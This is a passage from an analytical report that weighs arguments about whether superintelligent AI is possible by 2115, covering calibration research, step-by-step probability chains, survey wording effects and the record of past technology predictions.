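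No AI result could contradict the theorem, because it is about what happens as situations become increasingly complex. Results can only help show whether human behavior is one of the hard cases. Language models predict what people write far better than chance, and judges have taken one for the human in a Turing test, as one would expect if human behavior isn't a hard case. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that the likeness disappears under rigorous testing, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. It's hard to see what evidence could count against them under that rule.

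The dispute matters less for superintelligence than it seems, because the theorem is about imitating people. A client who hires a freelancer wants good work, whether or not a human would have done it that way. A system that learns mathematics by trying proofs and checking them isn't being trained to match D.

### Is the idea itself confused?

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued against the concept of superintelligence in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities rather than a single quantity, and that different minds have different mixtures of them, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. In his view humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either, because engineering involves trade-offs and no design can be the best at everything.

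Kelly is probably right that intelligence has many dimensions, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. It compares an AI with the best humans field by field. The idea of one AI beating them all is coherent, like the idea of one athlete beating every specialist in every event. Trade-offs between abilities are a decent reason to find that surprising, but they apply most strongly to designs with the same resources. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a data center can use millions of times as much. A group of specialist AIs working as one system could also avoid many of the trade-offs.

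Current AI solves famous problems in mathematics but does worse than freelancers on ordinary jobs. Kelly would have predicted this unevenness, but it doesn't show that AI will stay below human level in its weak areas.

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, reaches a similar-sounding conclusion by an opposite argument. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that human minds are already fully general. He calls people "universal explainers" because, given enough time and memory, they can understand anything that any mind can understand. He concludes that no mind could have ideas that are beyond us in principle. A machine could be faster and remember more, but people could use technology to do the same.

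Even if that's right, an AI with only those two advantages could still greatly exceed the best human minds in practically every field, for much the same reason that a physicist with a century to think would outperform one with a few days. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work, in less than four days. Bostrom's book counts speed as one form of superintelligence. Deutsch's view would rule out an AI whose discoveries no human could follow, however long they studied them. AI's recent proofs don't test this, since mathematicians can presumably work through them given time.

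Deutsch has also argued that AI researchers lack the philosophical understanding of creativity needed to build a universal explainer. He objects to known methods, but has no doubt that some method would work.

### The argument from brains

The main reason to think human-level AI is possible is that human-level intelligence already exists. It runs on about 1.4 kilograms of ordinary matter, and evolution produced it without any understanding of how it works. It would be strange if engineers could never build it too.

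A more formal version of the argument uses a principle that Deutsch proposed in 1985: a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists themselves, object that the principle is only a conjecture, that nobody could measure the starting state of a brain's roughly 10^26 particles, and that a perfect simulation would reproduce only one life history, without predicting the open world around it. The first two objections are fair. The third is irrelevant, because a simulated chemist wouldn't have to predict the world any better than a real chemist does.

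But the three objections don't defeat the informal version of the argument, because it doesn't require anyone to simulate anything. Brains show that some arrangement of matter is intelligent, and engineers might find another, just as a calculator does arithmetic without copying anyone's neurons. Anyone who rejects this argument has to explain what is special about biology or about the way evolution produced the brain.

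Deutsch offers a more general reason to expect success. He argues that people can bring about any physical change with the right knowledge, unless a law of nature forbids it. If a change stayed out of reach no matter what anyone knew, that would itself be a regularity in nature, and therefore a law. On this view, anyone who says that superintelligence is impossible has to name the law that forbids it. Gödel's theorem is the best-known candidate, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence.

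Neither argument shows when superintelligent AI might arrive. The right knowledge could take ten years or a thousand to find, and people might decide not to look for it. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to human brains, but that helps little in predicting how long engineers will need.

Brains prove that human-level intelligence is possible, but they don't prove that superhuman intelligence is, because nobody has ever found a brain far above the best human ones. Still, the human brain runs on a small energy supply and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had reached the limit of what matter can do. An AI as capable as a good scientist could also be copied thousands of times and run faster, without any new ideas about intelligence. It therefore seems much easier to defend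 the claim that AI could go from human-level to superhuman than the claim that it could reach human level in the first place. AI's results in mathematics support the first claim in one field, by showing that the ability of the best humans is not the limit there.

### How much each argument should move a forecaster

A forecaster who can't tell whether an argument is sound can give it partial weight. Its contribution to *q* is roughly the chance that it is right, multiplied by the chance that superintelligence would then be impossible. The numbers below are rough judgments, and other people will want to use their own.

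| Argument | Chance it is right | Chance that this rules out superintelligence | Added to *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Minds can't be modeled (Landgrebe and Smith) | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Learning human behavior is intractable (van Rooij and colleagues) | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| No mind can excel at everything (Kelly) | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| People are universal explainers (Deutsch) | 30% | 0% | 0% |

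These add up to about 3.4%, which is slightly too high because more than one of the arguments could be right. The figures in the second column are low mostly because brains exist and each argument has specific flaws. Landgrebe and Smith's argument adds the most to the total. It is no more likely to be right than Lucas's, but if it is right, it leaves hardly any route to superintelligence. A forecaster who gave it a 20% chance of being right would have a *q* of nearly 20%, so it is the argument most worth studying to estimate *q* accurately.

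There could be a good argument for impossibility that nobody has thought of, and *q* should allow for that. But people have been looking for a proof since at least 1961, and each failed attempt makes it a little less likely that one exists. Someone who started at 10% because they assumed the experts had a strong case for impossibility should lower that estimate.

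## Can the chance be as low as one in a million?

To get down to one in a million, someone who puts *q* at 3.4% would have to be almost certain that 89 years won't be enough, because doubting that superintelligence is possible can't lower the chance that far. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *On Overconfidence*, a reply to the 2015 commenter, is mostly about how people reach such numbers and only partly about AI. He admits that he isn't very sure he is right.

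### How often people are wrong when they feel sure

Alexander starts with experiments in which people answer true-or-false trivia questions and state how confident they are. By his figures, people who say they are 99% sure are wrong about 20% of the time. People who put their chance of being wrong at one in 100,000 are wrong 15% of the time, and those who put it at one in a million are wrong 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as they expect. In another experiment, people estimated how many numbers the Boston phone book contained by giving a range that should have missed the true number only 2% of the time. Their ranges missed it 40% of the time.

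These figures fit the results of experiments that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1977. Their subjects answered general-knowledge questions and were wrong on roughly 15% to 30% of the answers they had called completely certain. That is worse than Alexander's 5%, but a person who writes "100%" may be rounding up from 98%. So the psychologists also let people state their confidence as odds, which can distinguish one in a hundred from one in a million. The subjects were still overconfident, and they were even willing to bet money on their odds.

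In Alexander's figures, the error rate falls from 20% to 5% when confidence goes from "one in a hundred" to "one in a million". Extreme confidence therefore carries some information, but a 10,000-fold increase in confidence reduces errors only fourfold.

These results may not carry over from trivia to technology. Quiz writers like surprising answers, and some psychologists think this accounts for much of the overconfidence. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016) studied forecasters in a geopolitical tournament and found that their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, with a little overconfidence, mainly on the forecasts they were surest of. So we shouldn't apply the 5% from the quizzes directly to a forecast about AI.

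Still, bridge players and weather forecasters quickly and repeatedly find out whether they were right, and nobody has had that practice with forecasts about the next hundred years. Alexander also has an example that isn't trivia. Of about 1,400 people who answered a survey on the website Less Wrong, about 80 were at least 99.9% certain that there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% certain that there aren't. If all 250 were well calibrated, fewer than one of them should be wrong on average, but at least 80 are. A single question can't give a general error rate, but this one is much more like the question about AI than a question about the size of a phone book is.

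### The 27 volumes

Alexander also argues that someone who gives AI one chance in a million should expect to be able to make a million similar predictions about the coming century, such as that nobody will find a simple geoengineering fix for global warming, and be wrong about once. At 25 predictions per page, these would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, which has about 1,500 pages. Alexander thinks this would be especially hard because experts have often dismissed technologies that then arrived, as the physicist Ernest Rutherford did with nuclear power, and because the leading AI researchers in a survey by Müller and Bostrom thought AI within the century more likely than not.

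The word "similar" is a problem because anyone who can choose the predictions can easily fill the books. They could predict that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine in Belgium in 2031, then repeat the prediction for Bolivia. The predictions also wouldn't be independent. Someone could be wrong on hundreds of pages at once, or get through several volumes without a mistake, depending on whether they were right about how fast computers improve.

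Alexander knows that one can get almost any probability by choosing a different comparison. His example, written the year before the 2016 election, is Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming president. About 150 million Americans were eligible, which suggests one in 150 million. No woman had won in about 50 elections, which suggests less than one in 50. Candidates with her position in the polls won about half the time. He prefers the polls, as nearly everybody would, but it's hard to state a rule for why they are the right comparison.

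The 27 volumes show that a claim of one in a million needs a set of comparable predictions with a nearly perfect record, but they can't be used to estimate the probability of superintelligence. Such sets of predictions exist for some events.

### When a tiny probability is sound

It takes no expertise to say that a ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets and one winner has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Alexander could fill the 27 volumes by writing that each ticket holder in turn will lose. He compares this to throwing darts at a board that is only a millionth blue. Anyone can promise to miss the blue 999,999 times in a million on that board, but only a superb player could promise the same on a board that is half blue.

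A long record can also justify a tiny probability. To estimate the chance that someone will disprove Pythagoras' theorem next year, Alexander imagines 5,000 great theorems that have been checked as thoroughly and known for an average of 200 years. That makes a million theorem-years without a disproof, so he puts the rate at less than one per million theorem-years. The record doesn't quite support a rate that low, because if the true rate were exactly one per million, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no disproof. But the right answer can't be much higher, and the theorem's hundreds of separate proofs make a disproof even less likely.

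A hypothesis can also be improbable because it is so specific. An atheist doesn't have to give a particular god a 50% chance just because that god either exists or doesn't, since people could have proposed countless other gods. Alexander extends this to Hell, which would need mechanisms for judging, collecting and punishing souls. Most possible universes have none of these mechanisms.

The same reasoning doesn't show that superintelligence is improbable. Most arrangements of matter aren't intelligent, so one in a million would be far too high if engineers put parts together at random. But engineers try things, keep what works and have a great deal of money to do it with. The event is also much broader than "A Swiss laboratory will build a superintelligence in March 2061", because it includes success by any laboratory, using any method, in any year before 2116. There is also no lottery-like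 mechanism with known odds, and no long record of equally well-funded attempts that failed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Alexander's broadest point is that a probability can't be more reliable than the model that produced it. He gives the example of investment bankers who calculated that their trading strategy had a 1 in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in a given year. It missed them the next year, 2007, because of the financial crisis.

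Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. They were writing about catastrophes such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, for which physicists had calculated extremely small probabilities. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. An expert who reports the result of a calculation is reporting P(X | A). What everyone else wants to know is P(X).

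Suppose someone argues that superintelligence has a one in a million chance of arriving by 2115. Suppose also that the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of arrival is 20%. The overall chance is 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05, or about 1%. That is 10,000 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the original figure were one in a billion, the overall chance would still be about 1%.

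To keep the total at one in a million, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 5 in a million. Published science isn't that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers in which journals had retracted about 63 per million. The study estimated that journals would have retracted between 1,000 and 10,000 per million if they all got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers never get retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is higher. Even hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

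Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation from errors in the model and in the underlying theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of the isotope lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old when nobody knew that radioactive decay heats it from within, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error. People forecasting AI over a century are in a position more like Kelvin's than the bomb designers', because there is no accepted theory of what intelligence requires. The chance of a flaw in their forecasts therefore seems higher than 5%.

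The 20% is harder to defend. It should be the probability a person would give without the argument, and Ord and colleagues admit they have very little idea what this number should be in their own examples. If a determined skeptic said 1%, the result would be about one in 2,000, still 500 times the commenter's figure.

We can justifiably lower the estimate by finding more arguments that don't depend on each other. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using several such arguments. It argues that any black holes from the collider would quickly evaporate, that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge in the way a dangerous scenario requires, and that, if both arguments fail, the survival of certain dense stars still shows that the danger is negligible. If each argument against superintelligence had a 5% chance of being flawed, and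 superintelligence had a 20% chance of arriving if they all failed, it would take five independent arguments to get the chance below one in a million. Nobody has offered even one argument of that quality. The arguments for impossibility discussed above are each much more likely to be wrong than right.

The same reasoning counts against near-certainty that superintelligence will come. If an argument gives 99.9999%, with the same 5% chance that the argument is wrong and 20% chance of superintelligence if it is, the overall chance is about 96%. An estimate of 50% hardly changes, falling to 48.5%. The formula is therefore no reason to think that superintelligence is likely. It doesn't undermine a skeptic's estimate of 2%, and it counts against 98% about as much as it counts against one in a thousand. Alexander's essay reads as a complaint about people who dismiss AI, mostly because those were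 the people saying "one in a million".

One could also doubt that the formula applies here, or that people can estimate its inputs. Ord and colleagues answer by applying the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and one should take the original one in a million at face value, and a 10% chance that they are right and the answer is 1%. The overall chance is then still about one in a thousand.

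### Routes that nobody counted

A very low estimate also commits a person to views on things they may never have considered. In Alexander's first example, if there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far smarter than anyone who has lived, and a 1% chance that those people could then invent AI within the century, this route alone gives a one in 10,000 chance of AI. His second example is the theory that evolution had done the hard part of brain design by the time rats evolved, and that the rest was mostly scaling up. If there is a 10% chance that this is true and a 10% chance that researchers can build an AI at the level of a rat, this route gives a one in 100 chance.

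The inputs are invented, and Alexander doesn't pretend otherwise. They illustrate that each route to superintelligent AI adds to the total chance, so the total can stay below one in a million only if every route's chance is below one in a million, including routes nobody has thought of.

Low estimates usually come from the opposite procedure, which is to list the steps that must all succeed and multiply their probabilities. Twenty steps with a 50% chance each give about one in a million, although no single step looks unlikely. The most detailed estimate of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, so neither was hostile to the technology. They count AGI as transformative only if it can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they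 set at $25 an hour, and is in use on a large scale. That work includes physical labor, so robots are also required.

They estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. They repeated this for 2100 to show that their method could also produce high numbers. The last column below, added for this report, marks which steps matter for the question about 2115. One superintelligent system in one laboratory is enough for the answer to that question to be yes.

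| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 | Needed for one system to exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% | Yes |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | Not applied | Yes |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% | No |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% | 90% | No |
| Mass production of chips and power | 46% | 99% | No |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% | Yes |
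| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% | Yes |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 98% | Yes |
| All steps together | 0.4% | 41% | |

Even these skeptics about 2043 put the chance for the century far above one in a million. Ten steps would need an average chance of about 25% each to produce a figure that low, and the lowest figure in the 2100 column is 75%. Leaving out the steps that a single system doesn't need raises the 2043 estimate from 0.4% to about 9%, and the 2100 estimate from 41% to about 61%. The increase shows how much requiring cheap robots and mass production lowered the 2043 estimate. The higher figures still aren't forecasts of superintelligence, because the algorithms in the first step only have to match people.

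### What goes wrong in a long chain

The usual objection to such chains is that steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose ten steps each have a 60% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all succeed is 0.6%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that technology is easier than expected, in which case every step has a 95% chance, and that otherwise every step has a 25% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is now about 30%, fifty times as high. Anyone multiplying the probabilities therefore has to raise the later ones to account for earlier successes. In this example, the second step should get 80%, because the first step's success makes it more likely that technology is easier than expected.

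Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know about this problem. They cite the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six hurdles with a 50% chance each. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles probably has better than a 50% chance of clearing the sixth. They say their own figures allow for this, and that they would have given building chip factories and power plants a much lower chance if they hadn't assumed success in the earlier steps. They also point out that success can make later steps harder. If one country were close to transformative AGI, its rivals might start a war over it, and frightened voters might demand regulation.

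That is a fair reply, and it means that correlation doesn't always raise the final probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are less convincing on AI's effect on its own progress. If AI that falls short of transformative AGI can speed up the design of algorithms, chips and robots, then success in the early steps should make several of the later ones much more likely. They thought this unlikely, mainly because steam engines, electricity and computer-aided chip design had all fed back into their own production without any sudden jump in growth, but none of those technologies could do research.

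The other objection is that a chain leaves out alternative routes. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 41% chance that at least one works. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this by describing their steps so generally that any route would have to pass through them. This works well for "algorithms" but less well for robots, because a system that could do all intellectual work would transform the economy even if it couldn't unload a dishwasher.

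Three and a half years later, some of the steps look easier. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used self-driving cars as evidence that turning a good demonstration into a reliable product is slow, and said it wasn't obvious that AI drivers would match humans in quality and cost by 2043. Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, and by its own analysis its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*). Their point about rare situations has held up better. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

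The 16% for running costs now looks much too low. It came from a guess about how much computing an AGI would need and an expectation that hardware would become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year, through better software as well as hardware. At that rate, costs fall by a factor of 100,000 in four and a half years. The estimate applies to things AI can already do, and an AGI might start out extremely expensive, but it would probably not stay that expensive for long.

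A reader impressed by all this might raise the probabilities to 90% for the algorithms, 80% for faster learning, 60% for running costs, and 75% for avoiding a derailing war, since part of the period has passed without one. The answer for 2043 would then be about 5%, which is twelve times the original but still low because six other steps remain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and anyone who uses a chain like theirs should check the result against an estimate made another way.

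### Percentages and "1 in X"

People's estimates may also depend on how you ask for them. The clearest evidence comes from a survey of 912 college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. When the graduates gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or one in 20. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them examples such as the one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

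For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to one in 30 million. In both formats, the typical answer for AI was about half the typical answer for all causes. People seem to have had a fairly stable opinion about which risks are larger, but almost no opinion about how large they are. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely will give a small percentage when thinking in percentages, but one in many millions after reading about lightning.

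The experiment changed both the format and the list of examples, so it can't show which mattered more. The institute also didn't try it on the experts and superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting under the announcement, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are more used to thinking in probabilities. That's plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than 750,000-fold would be enormous.

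*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, uses the result as a warning about the wording of AI surveys in general. One of the institute's researchers replied that the 750,000-fold gap reflects the special difficulty of measuring low probabilities, which is separate from ordinary wording effects. The researcher is probably right, since someone who thinks an event has a 40% chance won't answer "one in a million" just because the question asks for odds.

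Neither side's numbers in the 2015 dispute can therefore be taken at face value. The calculator's menu of percentages may have led people to give higher answers than they otherwise would have. The commenter's "maybe 1 in a million or less" may have just meant "no". In that case, the commenter might have said 1% if asked for a percentage on the same day.

It is unclear whether anyone can do better. Morris (2023), writing with the institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked about them. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, partly in simulated worlds where the true probability is known. Until forecasters pass a test like that, "one in a million" and "one in a hundred thousand" are best read as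 the same answer.

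## How good is the record of predictions that a technology would or would not come?

Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear power is one of three such stories in the Slate Star Codex essay. In the others, an astronomer ruled out balloons, and an inventor who expected the airplane to take fifty years flew one two years later. The stories are mostly true, but the experts denied quite different things. The sample is also obviously biased, because an expert who said "never" and was right doesn't make a good anecdote.

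### What the famous skeptics denied

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the report from *The Times*. Rutherford was discussing a new accelerator that fired protons at atoms. A proton that split an atom could release far more energy than it carried, but most protons missed, so, he said, "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". This was a correct claim about one method, but the moonshine remark, which came immediately afterwards, sounds much broader.

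Newspapers abroad repeated the broad claim. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, said experiments had proved that hopes of releasing the atom's energy were moonshine. Today in Science History records a New York headline that began "Atom Powered World Absurd".

Alexander writes that the physicist Leo Szilard worked out how to produce nuclear power less than a day later. Szilard actually had only the idea of a chain reaction, which came to him that autumn while he waited at a London traffic light. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, the process could keep itself going, but he didn't know of any element that would do this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Rutherford was therefore wrong within ten years if he meant "never", though he was right if he meant "not with this accelerator". Backreaction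 summarizes a third reading by the historian John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford knew that neutrons might work and talked atomic power down on purpose to delay a terrible weapon. If so, this famous failed prediction wasn't sincere, but that's hard to establish so long afterwards.

The astronomer Joseph de Lalande comes closest to a flat denial. In Alexander's version, he told the French Academy that a hot-air balloon was impossible. The quotation seems to come from a letter of May 1782 to a Paris newspaper about an inventor's flying ship with beating wings. Lalande declared it impossible in every sense for a person to rise into the air or stay there. He had good reasons, based on how large the wings would need to be. But his conclusion covered every way of flying, including ones he hadn't considered, and in November 1783 two men flew over Paris in the Montgolfier brothers' balloon.

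Simon Newcomb, one of the most respected American scientists of his time, was more careful but still wrong. In articles of 1901 and 1903 he argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. He allowed that someone might discover a new metal or force. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with spruce, cotton cloth and a gasoline engine, all of which Newcomb knew about. He could fairly have called that first flight of 120 feet impractical, but within two years they were flying 24 miles.

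By his own account, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901, after a disappointing season with their gliders, that "man would not fly for fifty years". He knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, and he was wrong by 48 years. His error is a good reason to doubt that being close to a technology lets a person predict when it will arrive. It isn't evidence about how reliable denials of possibility are, because he was predicting a date and never thought flight was impossible.

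### Clarke's first law

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a rule from stories like these in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible, but "very probably wrong" when calling it impossible.

Clarke attributed the mistakes to two kinds of failure. In a *failure of nerve*, the skeptic has all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. Newcomb is his main example. In a *failure of imagination*, the skeptic reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke put Rutherford in the second group because in 1933 nobody knew that uranium could split and release more neutrons.

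The distinction is useful because other people can catch a failure of nerve at the time. An engineer in 1903 could have found the weak step in Newcomb's argument, but nobody could have discovered uranium fission by checking Rutherford's. The only protection against a failure of imagination is to leave some probability for discoveries that nobody can describe yet, as nobody could describe the transformer in 2015.

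Clarke's own examples count against his first law as a statistical claim. *Profiles of the Future* also lists inventions that people had long expected, and the blog post *Welcome to the Future* reproduces the list. It includes automobiles, submarines, spaceships, telephones and robots, as well as immortality, levitation, teleportation, telepathy and communication with the dead. A distinguished but elderly scientist who called the last five impossible would have been right about all of them so far.

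### The denials that nobody collects

In 1775, seven years before Lalande's letter, the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines, or for squaring the circle, trisecting an angle or doubling a cube. All four refusals still look right. Mathematicians have since proved that the three geometrical tasks are impossible with a ruler and compass, the only tools permitted. Collections of foolish predictions leave out these refusals and the thousands of similar ones in rejection letters from journals and patent offices.

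A collection of mistaken predictions doesn't show how often such predictions are wrong, because it leaves out the correct ones. Suppose scientists have publicly ruled out 10,000 inventions and engineers later built 100 of them. The scientists were right 99% of the time, but readers of a book about the 100 mistakes would conclude that scientists are nearly always wrong. The same book could be written if scientists had ruled out only 120 inventions, in which case they would have been wrong 83% of the time.

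To tell the cases apart, someone would have to collect experts' predictions that a technology will not come, at the time they are made, and count how many turn out to be wrong. No such dataset appears to exist. Even researchers who score old forecasts systematically work mostly with predictions that something *will* happen. So nobody knows how often experts who say "never" are wrong, and Clarke's "very probably" is a guess.

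The anecdotes do put some limit on how low the error rate of experts' denials could be. If such denials failed only once in a million times, even three real failures would imply about three million comparable denials by people of the standing of Lalande and Newcomb, far more than such people can have made. The anecdotes are therefore evidence against a rate as low as one in a million, but we can't tell from them whether it is 1% or 50%.

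### "Never" in 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a RAND Corporation study that let experts answer "never". Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. They formed six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel answered four rounds of questions about two months apart, and between rounds its members saw a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for unusual ones. This is the Delphi method, which is meant to let experts learn from each other without the most outspoken person dominating. For most developments, the panelists in effect gave the year by which the chance of success would reach 50%.

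The last column here is a present-day verdict.

| Development | Median answer | Middle half of answers | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Missed the whole range |
| Commercial ballistic transport around the globe | 2000 | 1985–never | Not yet |
| Brain-computer link that extends intelligence (science panel) | 2020 | 1990–never | Not beyond early medical devices |
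| Education by recording information directly on the brain | 2600 | 1997–never | No |
| Military force on the Moon | Never | 1999–never | No |
| Fleet of weapons in orbit around the Sun | Never | 2500–never | No |

Both median forecasts of "never" have held for 62 years, and hardly anyone has heard of them. They are weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of "never" can be proved wrong but can't be confirmed by any particular date, and nobody has tried very hard to build either system. A 1967 treaty also forbids military bases on the Moon. If people decide against doing something, an expert who said it would never happen can be right without knowing anything about whether it's possible.

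In an early round, Gordon and Helmer also asked the automation panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, a question very close to superintelligence. The answers varied widely, and at least a quarter were "never". Gordon and Helmer suspected that the wording was ambiguous, so they replaced the question with the one about IQ tests. By the final round, the middle half of the answers ran only from 1984 to 2000. The experts had come to agree on an easier question, but their range was still too early.

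Feedback between rounds also narrowed the answers to other questions. Across the repeated questions, the typical spread shrank to about five eighths of its original size. Agreement makes a forecast look more reliable, but fusion did not arrive within the narrow range that the forecasters settled on.

The panelists' answers also varied more for events they expected further in the future. On average, the middle half of the answers spanned about as many years as there were between the study and the median predicted date. For an event the median panelist expected in 2000, that range typically ran from 1988 to 2024. If the same proportions held for a median forecast of 2115 made today, the range would run from about 2085 to 2174. These ranges measure only how much experts disagree, and even experts who agree can be wrong.

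### Promises that failed or are late

Fusion is the standard example of a technology that is always said to be a few decades away. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that a method of controlling it would be found within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got about 3 megajoules out of a fuel pellet by hitting it with about 2 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers had drawn some 300 megajoules from the grid, so the process used far more energy than it produced, as Rutherford had complained of the proton beam. No fusion plant sells electricity yet. That isn't evidence that none ever will, and few physicists believe that, but the dates experts gave in the 1950s and 1960s were wrong.

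Early AI predictions have the same fault. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a person can do. Machines still can't do this in 2026, more than 40 years after his deadline.

Also in 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good predicted an *ultraintelligent machine*, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This definition is at least as demanding as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong too, but someone who gives an event a 55% chance expects to be wrong nearly half the time, so his error counts much less against him than Simon's does against Simon.

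In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, and whether the means existed by then depends on what counts as means. He also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the range has four years left. Giving a range was an improvement on Simon's single year, but Vinge didn't say how likely he thought it was to be right.

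Anecdotes about AI's failed promises have the same selection problem as anecdotes about failed denials. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to avoid this problem in 2012 by analyzing a collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Whenever the predictions were made, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon. They found no sign of the *Maes-Garreau law*, the idea that people predict human-level AI will arrive just before their own death. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, reports that in an edited version of the same data, the correlation between a person's age and the predicted wait was practically zero.

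People seldom write books about how nothing exciting will happen for a while, according to the notes. In a rough comparison of similar groups, the dates predicted for human-level AI were 0 to 23 years earlier in public statements than in surveys. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie ran the first known survey of AI researchers, and their answers were spread fairly evenly over 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Simon was famous but probably not typical, and it's unfair to treat his deadline as the field's official forecast.

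### Studies that count hits and misses

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each forecast on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as a success if its average grade was at least the second highest, which meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45 of the hundred met that standard. The experts gave high grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and business computers, and the lowest to those of human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

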